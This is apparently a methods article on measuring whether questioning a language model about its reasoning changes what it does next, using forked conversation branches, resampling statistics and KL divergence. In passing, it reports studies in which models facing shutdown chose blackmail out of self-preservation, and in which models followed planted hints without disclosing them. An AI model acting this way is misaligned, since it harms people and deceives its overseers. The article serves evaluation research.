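# Outcome Measures for Comparing Questioned and Unquestioned Branches of a Language Model

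## How a questioned and an unquestioned branch are made

In a branch comparison, the experimenter copies a conversation with a language model at a chosen point, asks the model about its reasoning in one copy only, and compares what follows in the two copies. The aim is to learn whether asking changes what the model does next. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found that a question about a model's internal state displaced the state they were trying to read. Their finding casts doubt on a common assumption among evaluators, who routinely ask models why they chose an answer, how sure they are, or whether they noticed a flaw in the task, and tend to treat the reply as a reading of something that was already there.

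Questioned and unquestioned branches can be compared on four kinds of outcome: the answers the model settles on over many repeated runs, its probabilities for the next piece of text, its internal activations, and its accuracy on tasks. All four are measured on the same pair of branches, and the meaning of any difference depends on how the experimenter built them. Few published experiments follow this design exactly. Much of the evidence comes from related experiments, such as those that remove or shorten a model's earlier reasoning instead of asking about it.

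### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. The model processes a chat as one sequence of tokens, made up of the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model), the user's messages and the model's replies, with special markers between them. At each position, the model holds a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The values at a given layer and position are the model's activations there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

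A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the model uses its token scores, called logits, without rescaling them. The log-odds of two tokens, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, then equals the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the leading tokens, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1.

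The model then samples one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Sampling is the only random step. If two runs draw different tokens early on, they can follow different reasoning to different answers. For this reason, Macar (2025) argues in *Thought Branches* for studying the distribution of chains of thought that a model could have written from the same starting text, rather than a single chain. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

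The model retains nothing between requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool, that the tool sends the full context with each request: the system prompt, every earlier message and the new one. An experimenter can therefore make a clean fork by copying that context, because it contains everything the model will work from.

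### Saving, forking and resampling

Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, provide a convenient notation, although they designed it for programmers who want to explore a side idea without cluttering the main conversation. A conversation state is an ordered sequence of messages. A checkpoint is an unchangeable snapshot of that state, and a branch is the snapshot plus the branch's own messages. Their system labels each checkpoint with a hash, a short code computed from its content, so identical histories receive identical labels.

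Suppose a model is partway through a multiple-choice problem. The experimenter pauses it at the fork point and saves the shared prefix, which is all the text so far, including the system prompt, any tool definitions and any earlier reasoning. In the questioned branch, Q, the model receives a message such as "What led you to rule out option C?" and replies. The unquestioned branch, U, skips this exchange. Both branches then get the same instruction to finish the problem, and the experimenter records each outcome. To get another resample, the experimenter restores the saved text and runs both branches again with new random draws.

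*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes cutting a reasoning trace and sampling continuations as the standard counterfactual tool for interpreting chains of thought. *Forking Fast* (2026) follows the usual procedure. It samples continuations at temperature 1.0, sorts each one into A, B, C, D or Other, and treats the counts as multinomial. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models, justifies averaging over such runs. It proves that fresh continuations from a restored prefix give an unbiased estimate of the expected outcome, provided the experimenter fixes the statistic before drawing them and chooses the fork point using only the original run. Trying ten fork points and reporting the one with the widest gap breaks the second condition and tends to overstate the gap.

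The questioning effect can now have a definition. For item i (one task with its shared prefix sᵢ) and an outcome Y,

effectᵢ = E[Y | sᵢ, Q] − E[Y | sᵢ, U]

where E stands for the expected value over the model's random draws. The experimenter estimates each term by averaging over that branch's resamples. Y might be 1 when the final answer is A and 0 otherwise, in which case the effect is a change in probability; it might also be a log-odds, an activation score or a mark for a correct answer. The order of subtraction is always Q minus U. KL divergence fits this definition less neatly, because it measures how far one whole distribution departs from another and has no sign. For a general claim the experimenter averages the effect over many items, and several forks from one transcript do not count as several independent items.

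### Three choices that fix the meaning of the effect

If U contains nothing in place of the question, the effect includes everything that came with the insertion: an additional turn, perhaps several hundred more tokens, an interruption of the task, and the subject of the question. An evaluator needs this combined effect to judge whether a questioned test run still resembles an ordinary one. To tell whether the subject mattered, the evaluator needs to add a control exchange to U, with a message and reply of similar length and format about something other than the model's reasoning. Martorell and Bianchi used this kind of control. They asked a model to rate how happy it was and, in the same format, how long its last response had been. The question about length shifted the internal reading just as far.

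Another reason to match length is that a reply gives the model more tokens in which to compute. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* compared continuations from points along a reasoning trace with fresh attempts at the same total budget. It found only 1 case in 178 where a point had value that the fresh attempts could not reproduce. That experiment involved no questions, but it suggests that extra computation could easily be mistaken for an effect of content. Where the budget allows, three branches (Q, an empty U and a U with a control exchange) separate the effect of interrupting from the effect of the topic.

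The second choice is what to do with the model's reply to the question. If the reply stays in the context, it can influence every later turn. For example, a model that has just defended option A continues with that defence in its context. Because the reply is sampled at random, an experimenter who wants to estimate the effect of asking should have the model write a new reply for every resample. One hundred continuations from a single stored reply measure the effect of that particular reply. Keeping the question but deleting the reply isolates the effect of the question's wording, though it leaves an odd-looking transcript. Deleting both gives Q the same text as U, so the effect on later turns is zero by construction. Martorell and Bianchi deleted both on purpose so that they could question the model at every turn without affecting the rest of the conversation.

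Two experiments on earlier reasoning indicate how much this choice could matter, although neither asked the model about that reasoning. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) continued the same task from the original reasoning history and from a compacted version of it. Over 172 pairs, the compacted version shortened later reasoning by a median of 32% (95% interval 24% to 39%). *Think or Remember* (2026) kept previous reasoning in one arm of each fork and dropped it in the other. In one set of 159 fork pairs on ScienceWorld, a collection of simulated science tasks, the model Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded 91 times with the reasoning and 87 times without it, but made 2,254 calls with it and 1,887 without it. The paper's main argument does not use that contrast, so it is an illustration at most. Questioning could plausibly produce a similar pattern, in which the success rate barely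 changes but the number of calls does.

The remaining choice is when to measure the outcome. The experimenter can do so as the model begins to respond to the inserted message, or after both branches have received an identical later message. Martorell and Bianchi measured it immediately. They compared the token that opens the answer to the rating question with the token that opens the reply to the user's real next message, so the two measurements differed only in the message just before them. This detects an immediate displacement, but part of any difference is unsurprising, because the model is about to write a single digit in one branch and an ordinary reply in the other. If both branches first receive the same later message, such as "Give your final answer: A, B, C or D", any remaining difference must come from further back in the context. Measuring later therefore tests whether an effect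 persists, and an effect that is large at first can be absent by then.

### A free check on the set-up

In these language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the tokens before it. Activations before the fork point must therefore be identical in Q and U, whatever the experimenter inserts afterwards. Anyone with access to the activations can check this by subtracting one branch from the other across the shared prefix. The result should be zero, apart from tiny rounding differences that arise when hardware adds the same numbers in a different order. A larger difference means that the two branches did not share the same prefix.

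Common causes of unintended differences between the branches are a clock time in the system prompt, padding that shifts token positions, and a tokenizer that merges the last characters of the prefix with the first characters of the insertion. Some chat templates also delete earlier reasoning when a new user message is added. This is especially harmful when U is empty, because the question then triggers the deletion only in Q, and the experimenter measures the effect of losing the reasoning.

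Users of a hosted model cannot see activations, but they can compare the requests. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* reports that the first requests in all 174 of its pairs differed only in the reasoning. Users can also compare the number of cached tokens in each branch. Anthropic's cache reuses the start of a request only where it matches exactly, so a lower count in one branch may mean that the start of its request differs, though an expired cache has the same effect. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a diagnostic tool that gives the reason for a cache miss.

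### The running example

The following numbers are invented. They describe one four-option question, and later sections apply each method to them. The questioned branch, Q, contains a question about the model's reasoning and the model's reply. The unquestioned branch, U, contains a control exchange. Both branches then receive the same request for a final answer, and the experimenter draws 100 resamples from each.

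| Final answer | U | Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 48 |
| B | 30 | 40 |
| C | 8 | 10 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

### What access each measurement needs

Answer counts like these require only the text of the responses, but measuring a shift in next-token probabilities requires access to those probabilities. Commercial interfaces return them as "logprobs", the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen token and a few leading alternatives. By late 2026 the major providers had withdrawn much of this access.

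OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs, and any temperature setting, unless they switch the model's reasoning off. They can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore don't return token probabilities. A trial request is still advisable before building a study on this. In one user's tests of the previous generation, reported in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when two were requested.

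Google announced token log probabilities (logprobs) for Gemini models on its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), then dropped them from newer models within about a year. A developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that this was intended for the 3.X models. Anthropic's interface offered no token probabilities through 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also rules out prefill, in which the experimenter writes the opening words of the model's reply so that the next token has to be the answer. Anthropic also rejects non-default temperatures on Claude Opus 5, so resampling still works there, but only at the provider's own settings.

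Anthropic's newer models limit where a question can be added. They return their reasoning as encrypted blocks, and the interface checks that nothing before a block has changed since the model produced it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other models. A question appended to the end of the shared prefix passes the check, but one inserted earlier in a finished transcript fails if the later reasoning is left in place. Developers can avoid the resulting error by having the interface discard the affected blocks, but that would remove reasoning from only one of the two branches. On Fable 5.2, replaying a branch from an unlinked account also removes reasoning from that branch, without raising an error.

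None of these services provides access to activations. Researchers who need them, or the full set of logits, run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Martorell and Bianchi used eight such models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Their results may not apply to the much larger commercial systems.

| Outcome | What it reads | Model access | Does sampling noise enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
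| Answer distribution | Final answers over many resamples of each branch | Text output | Yes, with every resample |
| Logit and KL shift | Scores or probabilities for the next token | Open weights for all tokens; logprobs for a few leading ones | Not for a fixed text; yes if the model's reply to the question is sampled |
| Activation difference | Residual stream at matched positions | Open weights | Not for a fixed text; yes if the model's reply to the question is sampled |
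| Task accuracy | Correct and incorrect answers over many items | Text output and an answer key | Yes, along with variation from the choice of items |

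## Answer distributions over many resamples

The most direct way to find out whether a question changed a model's behaviour is to run each branch to its end many times and count the answers. The counts reflect everything that happens after the fork point, including long stretches of reasoning in which a small early difference can grow or fade. However, two sets of runs differ by chance even if the question has no effect, and these differences are large for a single item.

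### From transcripts to counts

The experimenter runs both branches to a final answer, generating a new reply to the question in every resample of Q. The temperature should be the one at which people normally use the model. At a temperature near zero, the model may give its most likely answer almost every time, so a question that would have changed that answer's share at normal settings can have no visible effect.

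For multiple-choice items, a short script can extract the chosen letter. Mathematical answers must also be normalized so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. When the outcome is an action, a second model can sort the responses into categories. Macar, for example, used GPT-4.1-mini to sort a model's responses to a planned shutdown into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. In a branch comparison, the sorting model should see only the final response, because seeing the inserted question might affect its classification. The experimenter should settle the categories before looking at the counts, because merging two answers afterwards can create or hide a shift.

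Some runs end without a usable answer because the model reaches its token limit, refuses, or writes something the script can't read. These runs need their own category. Suppose U gives 60 A and 40 B, while Q gives 45 A, 40 B and 15 unfinished runs. If the experimenter drops the unfinished runs, B appears to rise from 40% to 47%, although the model chose B equally often in both branches. Dropping runs can also hide an effect. If Q had given 48 A, 32 B and 20 unfinished runs, the remaining runs would split 60% to 40%, just as in U, and the comparison would not show that a fifth of the runs in Q produced no answer. Questioning makes this problem more likely, because the reply uses tokens that the model might have needed to finish.

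An experimenter can also analyse the data twice, first marking unfinished responses as incorrect and then omitting them. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors*, in a side experiment that disabled parts of a model and measured its accuracy on mathematics problems. The two conditions scored 28% and 37% with the first method and 29% and 39% with the second, so the conclusion did not depend on the choice.

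### Measuring the shift

In the running example, the model answered A, B, C and D in 60, 30, 8 and 2 of 100 runs in U, and in 48, 40, 10 and 2 of 100 runs in Q. Write qᵢ and uᵢ for the share of answer i in each branch. The simplest measure is the change in one answer's probability. For A it is

q_A − u_A = 0.48 − 0.60 = −0.12

or a fall of 12 percentage points. Total variation distance covers all the answers at once:

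TV = ½ Σᵢ |qᵢ − uᵢ| = ½ (0.12 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0) = 0.12

This means that 12 of U's 100 answers would have to change to reproduce Q's counts. That number matches the fall in A because A is the only answer whose count fell.

KL divergence weights each change by its ratio:

KL(Q||U) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / uᵢ) = −0.107 + 0.115 + 0.022 + 0 = 0.030 nats

A person who saw one answer from Q, without knowing its branch, would gain very little evidence, 0.03 nats on average, that it came from Q and not from U. The value can depend on the order of the branches, and several papers put the unaltered distribution first, which corresponds to KL(U||Q). Here that also gives 0.030, but the two values can differ widely when the shift is large.

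All three measures use more of the data than a comparison of the most common answers, which would show no change here because A is the most common answer in both branches. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) tested several measures on models given altered prompts and found that measures computed from each item's full answer distribution, including KL, had far more statistical power than the rate at which the answer flipped.

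### How much KL arises by chance

Suppose that the question has no effect, so both branches draw from the same true distribution p over k possible answers. With n resamples in Q and m in U, the observed shares still scatter around p. When the scatter is small, KL is approximately

KL(Q||U) ≈ ½ Σᵢ (qᵢ − uᵢ)² / pᵢ

Each observed share has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by its sample size. The two samples are independent, so their variances add, and the expected value of (qᵢ − uᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). Putting this into the sum cancels the pᵢ underneath and leaves ½(1/n + 1/m) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ). The k shares add up to 1, so the remaining sum is k − 1, and

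E[KL] ≈ (k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

With four answers and 100 resamples per branch, the result is 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03. The KL in the running example is therefore at its noise floor, about what an experimenter would expect from running U twice and comparing the two sets of counts.

A chi-square test leads to the same conclusion. If the branches do not differ, the pooled counts predict 54, 35, 9 and 2 answers in each branch. Summing (observed − expected)²/expected over the eight cells gives 2.98 on 3 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.39. The two calculations agree because the chi-square statistic is roughly 100 times the KL at these sample sizes, and it averages k − 1, or 3, when the branches do not differ. Significance at the usual 5% level would require a statistic above 7.81, which corresponds to a KL of about 0.078.

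Chance alone would also produce an average total variation distance of about 0.08 with these answer shares and 100 resamples per branch, so the observed 0.12 is weaker evidence of an effect than it looks. The effect could still be real, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in A runs from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 2.

Adding items does not lower the floor. KL is never negative, so chance differences do not cancel in the average as signed changes would. With 100 resamples per branch, five hundred items would still average about 0.03 if questioning had no effect, and the extra items would only make that figure look more precise. The experimenter can estimate the floor by running the unchanged branch twice at the same sample size. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they sampled repeatedly from an unaltered prompt, at a temperature of 0.7, to see how much the answers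 varied.

The formula assumes that every answer has a realistic chance of appearing several times. If the model answers A in every run of both branches, the KL is exactly zero, whatever the formula predicts. For an item with one dominant answer and a few rare ones, a repeat run is a better guide than the formula.

### Answers missing from one branch

KL(Q||U) divides by U's shares, so it becomes infinite if the model gives an answer in Q that it never gives in U. Two such answers in 100 runs of Q are enough, even though they are weak evidence that the branches differ. An answer that appears in U but not in Q contributes zero, so it doesn't cause this problem.

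Since any finite sample can miss a rare answer, the average of the raw estimate over repeated experiments is infinite, which *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) describes as an infinite bias. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) notes that the raw estimate becomes efficient when the set of answers is fixed and the number of samples grows without limit, but this gives little assurance at 100 runs. The same paper shows that every estimator of KL has infinite worst-case error unless the two distributions are restricted in some way.

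The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant γ to every count, so that an answer's share becomes (count + γ)/(n + kγ). *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) examines estimators of this kind and explains that no sample size guarantees a finite error when raw frequencies are used.

In the running example, adding γ = 0.5 to every count lowers the KL only slightly, from 0.030 to 0.029. The effect is much larger when a count is zero. If D appeared twice in Q and never in U, D alone would contribute 0.039 nats with γ = 0.5 but 0.107 with γ = 0.01. Both amounts exceed the noise floor for the whole distribution, and they differ only because of the experimenter's choice of γ. The experimenter therefore has to fix γ in advance, apply it to both branches and report it with the result.

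Total variation distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence need no smoothing. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Yang and colleagues used alongside KL, is the mean of the KL divergences from each branch to the average of the two distributions. That average is above zero wherever either branch is, so the result is always finite. In the running example it is about 0.0075 nats.

### Permutation tests

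The chi-square test relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate when expected counts fall below about five, as they do for D. A permutation test avoids the approximation. The experimenter pools all 200 answers, shuffles them, deals them into two groups of 100 and recomputes the chosen measure. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large the measure tends to be when branch labels carry no information. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one, counting the real result as one of the shuffles. This works with any measure, including a smoothed KL, as long as it is computed the same way for every shuffle.

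*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies this test to outputs from an original and an altered prompt. The test is valid if the outputs are exchangeable when the alteration has no effect, meaning that any reordering of them is equally likely. This condition can fail if all of U runs on Monday and all of Q on Tuesday, because an overnight change to the provider's servers can be mistaken for an effect of the question. The experimenter should therefore alternate between branches. Reusing replies also violates the condition, because ten continuations from each of ten stored replies are not 100 independent resamples. Shuffling them individually makes the p-value too small.

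A non-significant result does not show that the two branches behave identically. As the same paper points out, the test detects only differences that the chosen score registers. For example, a test on final answers would miss the effect of a question that doubled the length of the reasoning without changing the answers.

### How many resamples one item needs

To detect a change in one answer's share from u to q, each branch needs about

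n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q(1 − q) + u(1 − u)] / (q − u)²

resamples. The 1.96 sets a two-sided false-positive rate of 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, where power is the chance of detecting a real change of that size. Detecting 60% against 48% takes about 267 resamples per branch. With the 100 used in the running example, the power is only about 40%, so an experimenter would miss a real 12-point change more often than not.

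| Resamples per branch | Average KL if nothing differs (four answers) | Average total variation if nothing differs (running example's shares) | Smallest change detectable at 80% power, near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.11 | 28 points |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.08 | 20 points |
| 390 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 5 points |

Halving the detectable change takes four times as many resamples. Changes in the share of a rare or near-certain answer are easier to detect because that share varies less between samples. From a base rate of 10%, 50 resamples per branch are enough to detect a rise of about 22 percentage points.

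These numbers apply only if the experimenter named the answer beforehand, for instance the correct one or the one the model was most likely to give at the fork point. Picking the answer whose probability changed most and then testing it as if it had been chosen in advance produces too many false positives. Testing all four answers together avoids this choice but requires more resamples, about 365 per branch for the shift in the running example. An experimenter who cares about the average effect rather than a particular item can use far fewer resamples per item, a trade-off that belongs under paired statistics.

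### Resampling around a reasoning sentence

The most detailed resampling studies alter the model's own reasoning rather than question the model. They compare what follows when a particular sentence is present with what follows when it is absent. Their effect sizes therefore do not estimate the effect of questioning, but their methods and difficulties also apply to comparisons of questioned and unquestioned branches.

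Bogdan and colleagues wanted to know which sentences in a chain of thought matter most. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and ten math problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences. For every sentence, they generated 100 rollouts (their word for resamples) that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, all at a temperature of 0.6. They then computed the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers.

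The model often rewrites the sentence that the experimenter removed. If the replacement means the same thing, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the sentence mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the rollouts whose replacement differed in meaning, which they measured using a model that converts sentences into numerical vectors. On this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations. However, the estimates become erratic when fewer than about ten rollouts remain after filtering.

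A similar complication could arise with questioning. A model that often checks its own work unprompted would already do in U much of what the question prompts it to do in Q. The measured effect would then be small even if self-checking strongly influenced the answer.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute. They interrupted the model at each sentence, made it answer immediately, and again compared the answers. By this measure, calculations appeared most important. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits a base-16 number has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. With full rollouts, accuracy jumped at that sentence. The forced answers did not show this jump because the model had not yet done the conversion. An experimenter who asks both branches for an immediate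 answer may therefore miss the effect of a question that changes the model's later reasoning, so the request should allow further reasoning unless the immediate answer is what matters.

*Thought Branches* applied the method to decisions instead of mathematics. Four models each played an email assistant at a fictional company. The company planned to wipe the assistant that afternoon, and company emails revealed that the executive responsible was having an affair. For each model, Macar took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence at a temperature of 0.7. Because a deleted idea can reappear several sentences later, a stricter measure counted only rollouts in which it never did. On that measure, sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival came first, had a KL of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan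 had more influence.

These values for self-preservation are very low, given that the noise-floor formula gives 0.05 for six outcome categories and 100 rollouts on each side. The most likely explanation is that most rollouts landed in one or two categories, where the formula overstates the noise. If so, some of the outcomes may have been nearly settled already, so no sentence could change them much. Macar presents the result as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part in the models' behaviour.

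Another of Macar's experiments is closer to a branch comparison. A model answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and 100 times without. Macar kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by at least 10 points, and for each chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Macar then removed the hint from the question and pasted increasingly long portions of that reasoning after it. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. If a question about reasoning acts the same way, a measurement soon after the fork point will understate its effect on the final answer. The selection step probably inflated the hint's apparent strength. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of such a difference is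 roughly 5 to 7 points, so some questions could have passed the 10-point threshold by luck.

Macar also found that sentences written by hand or taken from other transcripts changed a model's decisions much less than sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced itself in that context. Writing the model's reply to a question for it could therefore make the effect of questioning look smaller than it is. This concern doesn't apply to the user's question, which is ordinary input.

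### The case for a signed measure

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, also measured how much each reasoning step changes the outcome, but they rejected KL as the measure. They chose one answer, usually the one the model had originally reached, and measured a step's effect as the change in the probability of reaching that answer, estimated from 50 rollouts before the step and 50 after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote in two separate steps that it might have made a mistake. The first step changed nothing, while the second led to a sign error and raised the probability of the model's eventual answer from about 52% to about 94%.

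They object that KL has no sign, so it cannot show whether a step moved the model towards an answer or away from it, and that movement among answers nobody cares about can inflate it. The running example shows both problems. If A had risen by 12 points, with counts of 72, 20, 6 and 2 in Q, the KL would have been 0.033, almost the same as for the 12-point fall. If the two leading answers, A and B, had kept their counts while C and D swapped theirs, the KL would have been 0.083, nearly three times as large.

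The objection is sound where one answer is of special interest, but signed changes can cancel out. If questioning pushes the model towards A on half the items and away from it on the other half, the signed changes can average to zero, while total variation distance and KL both detect them. Researchers therefore need total variation distance or KL, compared with its noise floor, to test whether questioning changes anything at all, and the signed change to test whether it makes the model abandon its answer. Macar used KL for the six-way blackmail outcome and a signed difference for a yes-or-no hiring decision, where tracking a single answer loses no information.

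Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential only if it changed the probability by more than 0.1. With 50 rollouts on each side, a direct comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more, and they calculate that detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at every step. Running a z-test, a standard comparison of two proportions, on each pair of neighbouring steps is unreliable because a chain of thought can contain hundreds of steps, and each test is another chance for a false positive. In simulated series where the true probability never changed, tests for a change larger than 0.1 still flagged at least one step in 14% to 25% of series.

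The same weakness appeared in real data. Du and colleagues split the rollouts at random into two halves, used z-tests to flag steps in one half, and checked those steps in the other. Only 10% to 36% of the flagged steps passed again, and the direction of the change agreed in 51% to 69% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removed the false positives, but the corrected tests detected fewer than 5% of true jumps of 0.2.

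They solved this with changepoint detection, assuming that the probability stays level, jumps, and stays level again. An algorithm searched for the places where a jump fits the data best. They then pooled all rollouts within each level stretch, so a stretch of 25 steps supplied 1,250. They kept a jump only if it was at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and they could locate it at a single step. This procedure flagged fewer than 4 in 10,000 of the flat series, and 97% to 99% of its selections passed the split-half check. Its main weakness is gradual change. When the simulated probability climbed steadily over five or ten steps, the procedure usually attributed the whole climb to one step.

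The steps that survived were rare, about 2% for the smallest model with its extended reasoning mode off. Du and colleagues also found that the correct answer was likely from the first step in 24% of responses with this mode off and 61% with it on. In such cases, a question about the reasoning has little room to change the answer. This is one reason to choose items on which the model's answer varies across resamples, though any effect found on them may be much smaller on other items.

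The changepoint method pools a series of steps, which a single fork point does not provide. To use it, an experimenter would have to resample both branches at successive points in the reasoning after the question, as Macar did with the transplanted hints. Otherwise, the experimenter must choose between running several hundred resamples on one item and running fewer on each of many items.

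## Logit shifts and KL divergence at the next token

Answer counts are noisy because each run gives only one draw from the model's distribution. When the answer is a single token, such as a letter, an experimenter who can see the model's probabilities can read the distribution directly. The experimenter ends both branches with the same request, such as "Give your final answer: A, B, C or D", runs the model once on each, and records the probabilities for the next token. If the text is fixed, this measurement has no sampling noise. The 12-point fall in the running example takes about 267 resamples per branch to detect reliably, but it would be visible from one pass through each branch.

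Next-token probabilities describe the model's immediate answer. If the model normally reasons first, they may miss the effect of the question on that reasoning, as happened with the forced answers that Bogdan and colleagues tried. Once the model has finished reasoning, the next token mostly repeats the conclusion of one particular chain of thought, so measuring at that point doesn't solve the problem. Next-token measures therefore work best for tasks that the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

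### The log-odds shift

Suppose the next-token probabilities equal the shares in the running example, so that A has a probability of 0.60 in U and 0.48 in Q. The log-odds of A against everything else are

L(A) = ln [P(A) / (1 − P(A))]

and the log-odds shift is

L_Q(A) − L_U(A) = ln(0.48/0.52) − ln(0.60/0.40) = −0.08 − 0.41 = −0.49

An experimenter who wants to compare A only with B can use the log-odds of A against B instead. These fall from ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 to ln(0.48/0.40) = 0.18, a shift of −0.51.

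A raw logit can't replace the log-odds, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. If the logits of A and B are 20.0 and 19.3 in U, and 22.0 and 21.8 in Q, then A's logit is 2 higher in Q, but its lead over B has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.2.

The same answer can begin with several tokens, such as "A", "a" and "A" with a space in front, so the experimenter adds up their probabilities (not their logits) before taking the logarithm. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Survey Response Generation* when they had models simulate voters, counting both "donald" and "Tru" towards Donald Trump. They also point out that an unlikely option may receive no probability if the provider returns only the most likely tokens. The opposite error is to score a token that several options share. *Scoring the Wrong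 Question* (2026) warns that this can happen when the experimenter tokenizes each option in isolation, so the experimenter has to check the tokens within the actual prompt, in both branches.

Some options are several tokens long. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) scores each option by its average log-probability per token to avoid penalizing long options for their length. Comparing the same option across two branches does not require this correction, because the option's length is the same in both. The change in total log-probability is easier to interpret here, because its exponential is the ratio of the option's probabilities in the two branches.

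If the model's reply to the question stays in Q, the experimenter must draw several replies and take a reading after each. Averaging the probabilities before converting to log-odds gives a different result from averaging the log-odds directly. If A has a probability of 0.90 after one reply and 0.06 after another, the average probability is 0.48, with log-odds of −0.08, whereas the average of the two log-odds is −0.28. Averaging the probabilities first gives the figure that the share of A answers would approach as more answers are sampled.

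### KL over all tokens or over the answers

At the answer position, the experimenter can compute KL(Q||U) either over the whole vocabulary or over the answer tokens alone, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The two versions are closely related. If m_Q and m_U are the total probabilities of the answer tokens in each branch, then

KL_all = KL(m_Q||m_U) + m_Q × KL_answers + (1 − m_Q) × KL_other

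The first term compares how likely each branch is to give an answer token, and the last compares their distributions over non-answer tokens. Suppose U gives the four letters a total probability of 0.95 and Q gives them only 0.50, because the model now tends to begin with a phrase such as "Let me". If the letters keep their relative shares, the KL over answers is zero, but the first term alone is 0.83 nats. Reporting only the KL over answers would hide that the model is about half as likely to answer immediately, while reporting only the KL over all tokens would suggest a large effect on the answer when there is none. Reporting the KL over answers with m_Q and m_U avoids both problems.

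Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, used this kind of KL with a related intervention to decide which tokens to reward in training. They replaced one token of a model's reasoning with padding, kept everything after it, and measured how far the distribution over the final answer moved, with the unaltered distribution first in the KL. They tested the scores on 500 reasoning traces by swapping a token for the model's second choice and letting the model write the rest. The tokens with the highest KL included more whose replacement made a correct answer wrong than the tokens the model was most uncertain about did. This is some evidence that a measurement that takes little compute, made at the answer position, tracks real changes in outcome, at least for mathematics and for a 7-billion-parameter model.

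### Scoring longer texts

An experimenter who wants to compare more than one token can take a fixed continuation y and score it in both branches:

score(y) = Σₜ [ln q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) − ln u(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

A score of −2 means that Q is about 7.4 times less likely than U to produce this exact text. The individual terms show which words became less likely. If the text was sampled from U, however, its expected score is −KL(U||Q), which is below zero whenever the branches differ at all. A negative score for such a text doesn't show that the question made the model less likely to express its content. A text that the experimenter chose in advance, such as a statement of the correct answer, avoids this bias.

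Sequence KL covers every text the model could write. It is the expected score of a text drawn from Q:

KL(Q||U) = E_{y∼Q} [ln q(y) − ln u(y)]

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Consider the term for token t and hold the earlier tokens fixed. Its average over the possible values of token t is the ordinary KL between the branches' next-token distributions. Averaging over the earlier tokens, also drawn from Q, gives the chain rule:

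KL(Q||U) = Σₜ E_{y₁…yₜ₋₁∼Q} [ KL( q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) || u(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

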